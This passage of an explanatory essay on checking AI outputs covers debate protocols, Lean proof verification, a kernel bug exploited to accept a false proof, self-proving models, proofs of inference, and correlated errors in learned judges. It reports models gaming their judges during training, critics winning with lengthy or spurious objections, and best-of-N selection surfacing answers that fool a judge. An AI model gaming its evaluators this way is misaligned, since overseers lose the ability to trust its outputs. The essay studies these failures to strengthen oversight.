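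Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do much better if the judge is a black box. When each of the d levels has sensitivity at least ρ and the final questions are all different, a checker with at most 10% error needs at least 0.8 × ρ^d answers. For the first row of the table, that is about 700. The bound counts Bob's questions as well as the verifier's, so it doesn't contradict doubly-efficient debate, in which the verifier asks one question but Bob may have to work through all 9.5 billion. A different way of splitting up the argument may have a lower ρ, and knowing how the judge reaches answers could also help.

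### Debates with real judges

Irving and colleagues tested debate using a judge that classified digits from six pixels, like the classifier in Guan and colleagues' experiment. The judge's accuracy rose from 59.4% with random pixels to 88.9% when two competing agents chose the pixels. Later experiments with language models found clear gains mostly when the debaters could quote a text that the judge couldn't see, so these gains may come from the quotations rather than from better checking.

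In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.5 argue both sides of questions about little-known technologies. The judges chose between two statements before and after reading a debate. People's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, but it didn't improve when a single model argued for one answer. Groups of people using weighted voting went from 45.8% to 65.3%. Guessing gives 50%, so the individual judges started below chance and were still wrong 42.4% of the time after a debate. The study was designed so that about half of them held a false belief about the topic.

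Results for model judges varied. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that fall could be due to chance. In groups of similar model judges, those in the minority gave up right answers more often than wrong ones.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers an explanation for such differences. One model solved a problem and defended its answer, a second copy of that model criticised or endorsed the answer, and a weaker model judged whether it was right. The first three pairs in the table worked on programming problems, and the other two worked on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract grid puzzles. The last column compares the judge's macro-F1 score with and without the critic. This score gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers.

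| Debater | Judge | Solved by debater | Solved by judge | Change with critic (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7% | 65.2% | +14.0, or +7.3 with a simpler prompt |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 67.7% | 59.0% | +1.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5% | 12.5% | +14.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.5% | 28.8% | +15.7 |

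The debater was better than the judge at solving problems in all five pairs, but only three pairs gained. In those three, the critic was also better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic and judge were about equally good at this, and the judge checked less after hearing the critic, often just summarising the criticism. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule. Removing the later rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference, so these experiments drew almost entirely on one objection and made little use of the long alternation behind the PSPACE theorem.

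Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, used debate to train a model from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash class on mathematics problems, with the weaker Flash Lite as the judge. When the judge saw only the solutions, the model learned to exploit the judge's mistakes, so its rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell. When the same model also learned to write critiques for the judge, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer. Peak accuracy was 74.7% with debate and 72.6% without it, compared with 77.3% for training on the correct answers. The gain at the peak is small, but accuracy with debate also stayed near its peak, which is valuable when developers lack correct answers and so can't tell when to stop training. A still weaker judge was easier to exploit, though letting Alice reply to the critique made up for this.

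The result depended on limiting critiques to 150 words. Without a limit, Bob wrote longer and longer critiques and won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably lead models to exploit the judge unless developers restrict the players. They also describe a concurrent experiment by Wells and colleagues, in which solutions became more accurate but the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

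### Is the second prover honest and able?

Irving and colleagues based their proposal on the claim that in debate "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and said that only experiments could establish whether this holds in a given setting. The physics debates are evidence that it sometimes does not hold. Li and colleagues likewise call the need to identify the false part a serious obstacle for provers with limited computing power. Their own protocol requires Bob to understand only how the parts support the conclusion, but it does not cover fragile arguments.

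Provers must also know what the judge would say. In the proof for the noisy version of doubly-efficient debate with K = 1, an honest Alice predicts the judge's probabilities to within 1/1,200. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that assuming very accurate predictions may overestimate models' ability, and they leave open what happens if the judge is wrong about some questions.

Bob wins whenever the judge believes him, so his incentive to expose Alice's errors keeps him honest only if the judge rejects false objections. In the proofs the judge's answers are correct by definition, so a false objection fails when the verifier checks it. A learned judge can be swayed by something other than correctness, as it was by the critic that won by writing at length. An honest Alice with a correct solution could lose to such a critic, which would be a failure of completeness. Using one model for both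 roles, as Kenton and colleagues did, keeps the players evenly matched, but a model that doesn't recognise a kind of error may make it as Alice and miss it as Bob.

Bob's ability matters even more after training. In the 2023 proposal, nobody judges the debates at that stage, and users trust Alice's answer unless Bob objects. If he says nothing about the lease memo, the client can't tell whether the memo is right or he missed the clause. A law firm could plant misread clauses in other memos and count how many he finds, though he may miss other kinds of error more often.

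## Answers checked by an exact program

Debate works only if one of the provers is honest and good at finding flaws, but when a fixed program can check an answer, the user doesn't have to trust any prover. Researchers have built three kinds of system around such programs: proof assistants for formal mathematics, models that learn to prove each of their answers, and systems that prove cryptographically that a particular model produced a particular text. The soundness theorems apply to all three as stated, but they guarantee less than a user might assume.

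### How Lean checks a proof

About a century ago, David Hilbert defined a proof as a list of formal statements, each of which must either be an axiom of logic or follow from two earlier entries, A and "A implies B" (Nesterov, 2026, *Can AI truly prove anything?*). A program can check such a list without any information about why somebody wrote it.

Lean uses a different formal system, type theory, which is introduced in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026). Every statement is a type, and a proof of the statement is an expression of that type. A proof of "A implies B" is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. Suppose f proves "if the tenant gave notice, the tenant may leave" and a proves "the tenant gave notice". Then f(a) proves "the tenant may leave". If b proves "the tenant paid the rent", Lean rejects f(b) because the types don't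 match.

A small program called the kernel makes these checks. People and AI models write proofs in a more convenient language, and a larger program, the elaborator, expands them into full expressions. Even a faulty or malicious elaborator can't get a false theorem accepted, because the kernel checks whatever it receives. If the kernel is correct and Lean's axioms are consistent, the soundness error is zero against every prover. A rejection shows only that the submitted proof fails, not that the statement is false.

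This makes very long machine-written proofs usable. Hales recalls that formalising the proof of the Kepler conjecture took people about 20 work-years and 500,000 lines. In 2026 Anthropic's system formalised a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, using 13 million lines of Lean that nobody needs to read.

Someone still has to run the check. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about mathematics in Lean, reports that one attempt to compile the Fermat proof quickly ran out of memory and that another succeeded on a borrowed machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. A PCP could help a user without such a machine.

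### When the checker has a bug

In July 2026 Lean's kernel accepted a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture is that, from any positive whole number, repeatedly halving even numbers and replacing each odd number N with 3N + 1 eventually leads to 1. de Moura (2026) reports in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that Ramana Kumar produced the disproof with AI assistance and published it. The kernel had failed to check the type of an argument in one unusual kind of definition. According to the release note from Lean (2026), a malicious program could use this gap to prove any statement. The kernel's soundness error was therefore 1 against a prover that exploited the gap, however reliably it checked proofs from honest provers.

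The disproof also passed nanoda, an independently written checker, because the version Kumar used had an unrelated bug. Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, wrote that he knew of no case where an independent checker had caught a soundness error that a proof assistant's own kernel had missed. De Moura, who created Lean, replied in effect that the second checker had still made the attack harder, because it needed two different bugs. An OpenAI system then found more mistakes in the kernel, and nanoda caught all of them. That is a reasonable answer to Paulson, but one can't multiply the two checkers' error rates to estimate how often both will fail, because a prover searching for bugs can search both programs and build one proof that exploits a bug in each.

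*Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes con-leche, a Lean kernel with a machine-checked proof that it accepts only consistent mathematics, assuming that a version of set theory is consistent. The official kernel checked that proof, so the argument is slightly circular. The compiler that builds con-leche could also contain a bug, which a translation into another programming language guards against. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) recounts how people used con-leche to check an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis that appeared in November. Breitner, who created con-leche, had not seen any AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless somebody asked it to.

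### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an internal model, reporting progress on 372 open mathematical problems. About 45% of the manuscripts came with Lean code. The company withdrew three manuscripts the next day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. According to Actu Alt Plus' *OpenAI retire 3 manuscrits de maths produits par IA* (2026), OpenAI also corrected 14 manuscripts within 24 hours.

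None of the three withdrawn manuscripts had Lean code, as Xena notes. This is weak evidence that formalisation prevents errors. All three failed because of the same mistake, and about 55% of the manuscripts had no Lean code, so a randomly placed mistake would probably have been in one of those anyway. The kernel normally rejects a step that depends on a wrong sign, which is a much better reason for confidence.

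A manuscript can also come with Lean code that doesn't prove its main theorem. Of the 290 theorems that Xena counted as having code, about 38 had code that didn't state the main result. One manuscript offers a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra question that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean file is only a corollary from the paper, so the code doesn't prove the conjecture. OpenAI never claimed that it did, but a reader who saw only that the manuscript "comes with Lean code" could easily have assumed so.

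### Whether the formal statement is the intended one

Bill Gasarch, in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* (Computational Complexity, 2026), worries less about bugs in Lean than about mistakes in expressing a theorem in it, because Lean may then verify a different theorem from the one people intended. Such a mistake would violate the fourth premise of the argument from easy checking, that the verifier checks what we want.

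Xena gives a Lean statement of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right and compiles but is false. The statement is that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b and c when n is at least 3. Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

People would soon notice that mistake, since nobody could prove the statement. A mistake that makes a statement easier to prove is more dangerous. Suppose a user wants a verified program for sorting lists and specifies only that the output must be in order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification, and Lean would accept a proof that it does. The user also has to require that the output contain the same items as the input.

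Reading a statement usually takes far less work than reading its proof. Fermat's Last Theorem takes a line or two to state. But the statement of the classification of finite simple groups, which the company Axiom has formalised, depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. According to Xena, nobody was known to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups. Xena gives Axiom's successful proof as the strongest evidence that the statement is right, presumably because a wrong definition would probably have made the statement false. This evidence is weaker when the prover also writes the definitions, because it can choose ones that make the proof easier.

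A user can reduce this risk by writing the statement before the model starts work. Lean's Comparator tool takes a file containing the theorem, a file containing the proposed proof, and a list of axioms that the proof may use. The model then can't pass the check by changing the statement, but a person still has to make sure the statement expresses what they meant to prove.

### A correct theorem with a different proof

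Even if the formal statement is right, the Lean code may not check the argument in the accompanying paper. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave ChatGPT a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factored the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, where the polynomial equals 1. When they asked for a Lean version of this argument, ChatGPT used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted this correct proof of the theorem even though the original proof was wrong.

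Bastounis and colleagues found similar differences in OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. In September 2026, the company announced a proof that solutions can break down in finite time. In one lemma, the paper bounds a function's derivatives using four additional derivatives of another function, while the closest Lean result uses five, which makes it weaker. For another estimate, the paper and the Lean code have different bounds and different arguments. Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that the written proof is wrong, and they accept that the Lean code shows the theorem is correct.

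The Lean proof is enough for a reader who only needs to know whether solutions can break down, but not for a mathematician who wants to reuse the paper's four-derivative bound, which Lean never checked. Teachers also have a reason to care whether a translation matches the written proof, because a translator that quietly repaired wrong steps would lead students to believe that their own proofs were right. Experts reviewed 137 written proofs from user studies for *LeanSide* (2026), a system that helps students check their proofs, and found at least one wrong step in 57 of them.

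Bastounis and colleagues also show that faithfully translating mathematical text in general is harder than the halting problem. Like Wentworth's halting example, this result is about handling every possible input, so an expert can still compare a single lemma with its Lean version, as Bastounis and colleagues did. Xena is more optimistic about the October manuscripts and sees no reason to expect them to fail the necessary tests, though in many cases nobody had yet run those tests. Gasarch expects people to eventually read the proofs and fix them if needed.

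Other critics object that a checked proof may teach nobody anything. Cutts (2026), in *AI is turning math into a science*, reports that the Riemann hypothesis proof came with a four-page paper, while the AI-written draft of a conventional proof ran to 250,000 pages and stayed unpublished. DeMillo and Lipton (2026), in *The Industrialization of Noise*, argue that a theorem becomes credible when people read, criticise and reuse its proof, and that a flood of unread manuscripts uses up the attention this takes. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, would reserve the word "proof" for arguments that people can share and understand. Benjamin Friedman, in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), considers believing a theorem because Lean accepted it to be basically an appeal to authority, although he does believe such theorems.

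These are good reasons for mathematicians to want more than a Lean file. They matter less to an overseer, who often needs to rely on work without understanding it. A checker that rejects every false proof serves that purpose, provided the overseer understands the statement being proved.

### Models that prove their own answers

A developer can also train a model to supply a proof with every answer. *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) starts with the example of a student who knows that a model gets 90% of algebra questions right and wants to know whether its answer to one particular question is correct. The student can't determine that from the average. In the paper's scheme, the model gives an answer y to a question x and then has to prove to a fixed verifier V that y is correct. V may send the model further questions.

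The definition combines two guarantees of different kinds:

- **Soundness.** V accepts a wrong answer with probability at most s, whatever the question or prover.
- **Verifiability.** For questions drawn from a stated distribution μ, the model gives an answer and gets V to accept it with probability at least β.

Soundness depends only on the verifier V, so it can be proved once and holds for any model, including one that produces deceptive proofs. Verifiability is harder to guarantee because it is a property of the trained model. The verifier's completeness ensures that some honest prover could prove every correct answer, but training produces only an imitation of that prover, which may fail on unusual questions. Developers can therefore only measure the model's average success.

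V accepts either because the answer is right or because V has made a mistake. A mistake has probability at most s, so the model must be right at least β − s of the time.

The experiments used the greatest common divisor, the largest whole number that divides two others. For 252 and 198 it is 18. A model can prove this with two more numbers, 4 and −5, and the verifier makes two checks:

1. 18 divides both numbers, since 252 = 14 × 18 and 198 = 11 × 18.
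2. 4 × 252 − 5 × 198 = 1,008 − 990 = 18.

The first check shows that 18 is a common divisor. The second shows that no common divisor is larger, because any number that divides both 252 and 198 must also divide 4 × 252 − 5 × 198, which is 18. An answer of 36 fails the first check, since 36 doesn't divide 198. An answer of 9 passes the first check but can't pass the second, because every sum of multiples of 252 and 198 is a multiple of 18. Here s is zero, and the verifier needs only a few multiplications and divisions.

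Amit and colleagues trained a small transformer, with 6.7 million parameters, on pairs of numbers up to 10,000. One version learned from transcripts in which an honest prover convinces the verifier. Another learned from transcripts that also included intermediate steps of the calculation.

| Training data | Correct answers | Correct answers with an accepted proof |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | None |
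| Proof transcripts | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| Proof transcripts with intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.7% |

Learning to write proofs made the model slightly less accurate, but its user can now tell which answers to rely on. The best version gives an answer with a valid proof 96.7% of the time. Another 1.9% of its answers are correct but lack a valid proof, and 1.4% are wrong. For the version trained without intermediate steps, about 97% of the answers that the verifier rejected were correct, so a rejection is little evidence that an answer is wrong.

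The 96.7% applies to the numbers used in the test. If a user asks about 20-digit numbers, the model may fail nearly every time, though the verifier's guarantee stays the same. The paper also proves that learning from transcripts converges, but under conditions, such as convexity, that neural networks don't generally satisfy.

A second training method rewards the model whenever the verifier accepts. Because the verifier is exact, a wrong answer earns a reward with probability at most s. The model can still fail to learn if it almost never produces an acceptable proof at the start of training.

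Amit and colleagues point out that models that write Lean proofs fit the same definition, with Lean as the verifier. Fortnow noted that OpenAI's model had solved under 10% of the problems given to it, and fewer than half of its October manuscripts came with any Lean code. The model's verifiability on those problems was therefore low, but this did not affect the soundness of the proofs that Lean accepted.

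The method needs a precise definition of a correct answer, and the lease memo's advice has none. It also needs a verifier that does less work than the prover. Interactive proofs provide such verifiers for every problem in PSPACE, but an honest prover may need far more computing power than any model has.

### Proving which model wrote an answer

Suppose the client pays a company for a memo from an expensive language model. The company could run a cheaper model and keep the difference. Cryptographic proofs of inference, which are practical descendants of PCPs, let the client detect this without running the expensive model. In outline, a typical system works like this:

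1. The company commits to the model's weights by publishing a cryptographic fingerprint of them.
2. It runs the model and expresses the calculation as equations in arithmetic modulo a large prime, with rounded whole numbers in place of decimals.
3. It uses the sum-check protocol to reduce claims about whole matrices to claims about a few polynomials at random points. For operations that don't fit a simple polynomial, it shows that each pair of input and output appears in a fixed table.
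4. It proves that the values at those points agree with the committed weights.
5. It derives the "random" points from a hash of everything it has written so far, which turns the conversation into a single file that anyone can check.

Sum-check can work on a language model's arithmetic because the arithmetic has a formula, which the verifier can evaluate at any point. It failed with a lawyer because the lawyer's judgment is undefined at (7, 5). The company can retry in private until it gets convenient points, so the chance of error in each attempt has to be extremely small. The guarantee also assumes that the company can't break the cryptography.

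Such proofs can be much shorter than the calculation. In one common design, the prover writes a long PCP-like string, arranges it in a tree of hashes and publishes only the top hash. To reveal one symbol of a string of 2^30 symbols, the prover supplies the symbol and 30 hashes of 32 bytes each, which total 960 bytes. Revealing 100 symbols takes about 96 kilobytes, and doubling the string's length adds only 3.2 kilobytes.

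Most of the computation goes into producing the proof. Pal, Zahran and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs*, wrote that the best zero-knowledge methods, which reveal nothing beyond the truth of the claim, were still thousands of times slower than running the model. A few months later, Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues (2026), in *DeepProve*, reported a system 20 to 60 times faster than earlier ones. It can prove about 174 tokens per minute for GPT-2, OpenAI's model from 2019, and 86 for Gemma 3, an open model from Google. Verification takes 1 to 3.7 seconds.

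At those speeds, proving that Gemma 3 wrote a 1,000-token memo takes nearly 12 minutes. Spreading the work over several machines raised DeepProve's top speed to 1,855 tokens per minute, at which proving a memo of that length would take about half a minute. But a client with the weights of such a small model could simply run it again. The proofs would be most valuable when the model is very large or its weights are secret, but for the largest models they are probably still too slow for everyday use.

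Pal and colleagues propose a check that needs less computation but gives a weaker guarantee. The user hides three extra tokens at random positions in an encrypted prompt, arranged so that they don't affect the rest. The provider runs the model without being able to read the prompt, and the user compares the model's output scores for the hidden tokens with stored scores from the genuine model. Repeated runs of the same model differed by at most 10.9 on their distance measure. Every substitute they tried differed by at least 471, even a copy of the genuine model given one extra training step.

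A version of this check was about 15 times faster than the best zero-knowledge method on one pass through Llama-2-7B. But it is a spot check, so if the prompt has 100 tokens, a provider that leaves out one token at random still passes about 97% of the time. The provider saves almost nothing this way, but a cryptographic proof would rule out such omissions.

A valid proof of inference establishes that a model with certain weights, given a certain input, produced a certain output. If the model misreads clause 14, the company can prove just as easily that the model wrote the mistaken advice. If the claim doesn't cover the full prompt, the company could also have hidden an instruction in it to favour landlords. Models usually choose each token partly at random, so unless the proof fixes the random choices in advance, the company could generate 50 memos and send the one it liked best.

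Proofs of origin can still support oversight. A regulator that has tested one version of a model could require evidence that a company is using that version. A company could also prove that a particular learned judge approved the lease memo. The client would then know that the approval was genuine, but not how often that judge approves bad advice.

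## Random errors, shared errors and rare correct answers in learned judges

A developer can test a learned judge on answers known to be right or wrong and measure two rates. The true positive rate, t, is the share of right answers that the judge accepts. The false positive rate, f, is the share of wrong answers that it accepts. These resemble a verifier's completeness c and soundness s, but s bounds the probability, over the verifier's fresh coin tosses, of accepting any wrong answer, whereas f is only an average over the wrong answers in the test.

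Two judges can both have f = 0.1 but make different kinds of errors. One might randomly accept any wrong answer with probability 10%. Another might always accept the same tenth of wrong answers and always reject the rest. A developer who runs each test answer once can't tell them apart. Requiring three acceptances in a row cuts f to 0.001 for the random judge but leaves it at 0.1 for the consistent one, and real judges fall somewhere in between.

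### Independent errors

Suppose each vote is right with probability a, where a is above one half on every question, and errors are independent across votes. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sums of independent random quantities, then implies that the majority of k votes is wrong with probability at most e^(−2k(a − 1/2)²). At 70% accuracy this is e^(−0.08k), which falls below 1% at 58 votes, or 59 to avoid ties. The bound is loose, and an exact calculation shows that 31 votes are enough. At 55% accuracy, about 920 votes are needed to bring the bound down to 1%.

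So independent errors are nearly as harmless as those in ideal amplification. *Computing with Noisy Information* (Feige, Raghavan and colleagues, 1994) extended this to whole computations. A computation that asks d questions can keep its probability of a wrong output to at most Q by asking each question on the order of log(d/Q) times and using the majority answers. For a contract with 1,000 passages and an overall error of 1%, each majority may be wrong at most once in 100,000 times. If each vote is right 70% of the time, 145 votes per passage are enough.

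Feige and colleagues proved that some problems, such as merging two sorted lists or finding whether the number of yes answers is odd, need more votes per question as they get longer. Deciding whether every passage in the contract is acceptable is easier, because the average number of votes per passage needn't grow with the contract's length.

Their model lets accuracy vary between questions, but it must stay above one half on every question. A judge that is always right on 70% of questions and always wrong on the other 30% doesn't qualify, although its measured accuracy is the same as that of a judge with a 70% chance of being right on each question.

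### Errors that votes share

In a simple model with both random and shared errors, a judge misunderstands 10% of questions and gets every vote on them wrong. On the other 90%, its votes are independent and right 77.8% of the time, so its overall accuracy is 70%.

| Votes | Majority wrong if all errors are independent | Majority wrong if the judge misunderstands 10% of questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
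| 5 | 16.3% | 16.9% |
| 31 | 0.95% | 10.03% |

The two judges have almost the same error rate with five votes, but with 31 votes one makes ten times as many mistakes as the other. No number of further votes will bring the worse judge's error rate below 10%, so a developer who extrapolated from the first few votes would greatly overestimate how much more votes would help it.

*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) uses a more general model, in which a single vote accepts each answer with its own probability q. A majority of many votes then accepts nearly every answer with q above one half and rejects nearly every answer with q below it. Voting therefore removes most mistakes that a single vote makes less than half the time, but makes more frequent mistakes almost certain. If a single vote accepts a particular wrong answer 60% of the time, a majority of many votes will accept it almost every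 time.

Iyengar tested this on public data in which eight language models had judged another model's answers to MATH-500, a set of competition problems. A third of the 11,015 wrong answers were each accepted by at least six of the eight. When each vote came from one of the eight models, chosen at random, going from one vote to a majority of nine raised acceptance of wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4%, and of right answers from 93.1% to 95.5%. Acceptance of wrong answers grew by the larger factor, so an accepted answer became very slightly less likely to be right. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, nine votes accepted a quarter fewer wrong answers than one vote, and the answers finally chosen were right up to 4.8 percentage points more often. Because the effect of extra votes differs between tasks, it has to be measured for each one.

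Shared errors can also lead a judge to reject right answers. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) describes a judge that voted 16 times on whole solutions to problems from the Putnam, a university mathematics competition. The researchers wanted a threshold at which it would reject no more than about 5% of valid solutions. But all 16 votes had gone against at least two of the 100 valid solutions they used to set the threshold, so even a unanimous vote was not enough to justify rejection, and the method rejected none of 58 invalid solutions. When the judge voted on specific proposed errors instead, again 16 times each, it rejected 45 of the 58 invalid solutions and 2 of 50 valid ones.

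### How often different models err together

Different models often make the same mistakes, which limits the benefit of collecting votes from several of them. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had guessed at random among the wrong options. On a second set of questions, with 349 models, they chose the same wrong option 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company agreed more than others. More accurate models also shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

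Statisticians summarise this with an effective number of votes. If the average correlation between judges' errors is ρ, the average of n votes varies as much as the average of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent votes. This can never exceed 1/ρ, however many judges take part.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The average correlation between judges was 0.39, which made the nine votes equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. With that correlation, a panel of any size would be equivalent to at most 2.6. The majority was right 72% of the time, about the same as the best single judge (71.8%), while a simulation of the same judges with independent errors predicted about 94%. More sophisticated ways of weighting the votes closed at most 11% of that gap, even with access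 to the right answers. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, compared with less than one expected if their errors were independent. When the judges were unanimous, they were right 90.9% of the time.

Some of those errors may be reasonable disagreements. Kohli took the majority opinion of 100 people as the truth and deliberately included items on which people were divided. But the pattern also appears on other tasks. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models choose the better of two responses, and compared several panels on the same 400 pairs:

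| Panel | Average correlation of errors | Effective votes | Majority right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open models | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| Six frontier models | 0.44 | 1.9 | 90.0% |
| GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 only | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| All eleven | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 come from three companies, yet they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The errors of frontier models were almost unrelated to those of small open models, with a correlation of 0.07, so the mixed panel has the highest effective number of votes. It still did slightly worse than the three frontier models alone, because the small models are much less accurate. On 300 pairs about safety, where the frontier models had less of an advantage, the mixed panel did best, with 71.3% against 68.0%. The effective number of votes measures how much the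 judges' errors overlap, so a user who wants accuracy also needs to know how accurate each judge is.

If every judge accepts a wrong answer, no voting rule can reject it without rejecting every other answer too. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) found that requiring three judges to approve unanimously, which is stricter than requiring a majority, still let through 16.4% of the wrong programs that a small model had written. That is 2.4 times the rate expected if the judges' errors were independent.

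### When right answers are rare

The chance that an accepted answer is right depends on how many of the candidates are right. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of right answers (t = 0.9) and 10% of wrong ones (f = 0.1). If 100 of 1,000 candidates are right, it accepts 90 right answers and 90 wrong ones, so half of the accepted answers are right. If only 10 are right, it accepts 9 right answers and 99 wrong ones, so about 8% of the accepted answers are right.

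In general, if a share p of the candidates is right, the share of accepted answers that are right is

pt / (pt + (1 − p)f).

This is called precision. Acceptance multiplies the odds that an answer is right by t/f, which is 9 for this judge, so odds of 1 to 9 become even and odds of 1 to 99 become 1 to 11.

The same judge can therefore be adequate for easy work and nearly useless for hard work. By Kong and colleagues' figures, GPT-5.5 as a judge of proofs has a precision of 75% when half the proofs are valid. If one proof in ten were valid, its precision would be 25%. OpenAI's internal model solved fewer than one in ten of the open problems the company gave it in 2026. If it had answered every problem and a judge with t = 0.9 and f = 0.1 had screened the answers, more than half of the accepted answers would have been wrong. A proof checker with f = 0 has a precision of 100% however rare valid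 proofs are.

When right answers are rare, it is also hard to confirm that a learned judge is accurate enough. Suppose 1% of candidates are right, t is 0.9, and the user wants 99% of accepted answers to be right. Then f has to be below about 1 in 10,900. To establish this with 95% confidence, a developer would have to test the judge on about 33,000 wrong answers and see it reject every one. Five independent acceptances in a row would be enough for the judge in the example, since together they multiply the odds that an answer is right by 9^5, but repeating the test adds no evidence if the judge accepts the same wrong answers every time.

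### Trying again until an answer passes

Rare right answers may seem a small problem when a model can simply try again. If each attempt at a problem is right with probability p, the chance that N attempts include a right one is 1 − (1 − p)^N, which approaches certainty. But somebody still has to pick it out. Iyengar derives the chance that a random accepted answer is right, counting it as a failure if the judge accepts none. With s now standing for pt + (1 − p)f, the probability that the judge accepts a single attempt, it is

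(pt / s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N).

The second factor approaches 1 as N grows, and the first is the precision, which doesn't depend on N. For the judge with t = 0.9 and f = 0.1 and a problem with p = 0.1:

| Attempts | At least one is right | The chosen answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 9% |
| 10 | 65% | 43% |
| 100 | more than 99.99% | 50% |

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, showed that this ceiling matters for code. They had models write solutions to short programming problems until one passed the benchmark's ordinary tests, then ran a much larger set of tests on it. Weaker models' passing solutions were wrong more often. A weak model can't catch up with a strong one, however many attempts it makes, if its passing solutions are right less often than the strong model's first attempts. Several models in the study were in that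 position relative to GPT-4o.

Iyengar reports the seemingly opposite result that stronger models' wrong programs pass the tests more often. The share of wrong programs that pass, f, rises from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, an early open model, to 31% for GPT-4o. Both findings can hold because the other concerns the share of passing programs that are wrong. If tests accept every correct program, a model that is right 10% of the time with f = 1.5% has a precision of 88%, and one that is right 90% of the time with f = 31% has a precision of 97%. Because f varies between models, a developer who moves a judge to a new prover has to measure it again.

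Precision also falls as attempts continue, because the problems that remain tend to be harder. Suppose the judge faces an easy problem with p = 0.5 and a hard one with p = 0.01. It accepts half of all attempts at the easy problem, so it has almost certainly accepted one within ten attempts. For the hard problem, the chance that it has accepted nothing by then is 32%, and when it does accept an answer, that answer is right only 8% of the time. Stroebl and colleagues observed this effect, and *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) reports it for mathematics. When people rechecked accepted solutions, the share of wrong ones was higher on problems that had taken more attempts.

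A wrong program that passes its tests can do more harm than no program. When Stroebl and colleagues set the penalty for a wrong solution at four times the reward for a right one, the best limit on attempts was five or fewer for all four models they examined, even if computing was free. With a high enough penalty, the best limit is zero. A judge can also do harm by being too strict. In Iyengar's data on software repairs, an AI agent solved 32.5% of problems with one attempt at each. Discarding the repairs that a learned judge rated below 0.5 lowered this to 25.1%, because some of the discarded repairs were correct and the agent had no second attempt.

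### Choosing the highest score

Many systems use best-of-N selection, which generates N candidates and submits the one with the highest score instead of accepting or rejecting each one. A candidate can score highest because it is good or because the judge overrates it, and adding candidates creates more chances for a large overestimate. This resembles the winner's curse at auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value.

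Imagine that half of a model's answers to a question are right. Another 49% are wrong in ways that the judge recognises, and 1% are wrong in a way that earns them the top score. The judge misjudges only one answer in a hundred. The chosen answer is right whenever the candidates include a right answer and none of the overrated kind, which has probability 0.99^N − 0.49^N:

| Candidates (N) | Chosen answer is right |
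|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 6 | 93% |
| 100 | 37% |
| 500 | 0.7% |

Selecting the answers a judge scores highest removes ordinary mistakes at first, but further selection finds the rare wrong answers that fool the judge. A judge can have a false positive rate of 2% and still have a soundness error of 1, if one kind of wrong answer always passes. The average error rate can't stand in for soundness, because the answers that reach the user are not an average sample. Models can also deceive judges deliberately.

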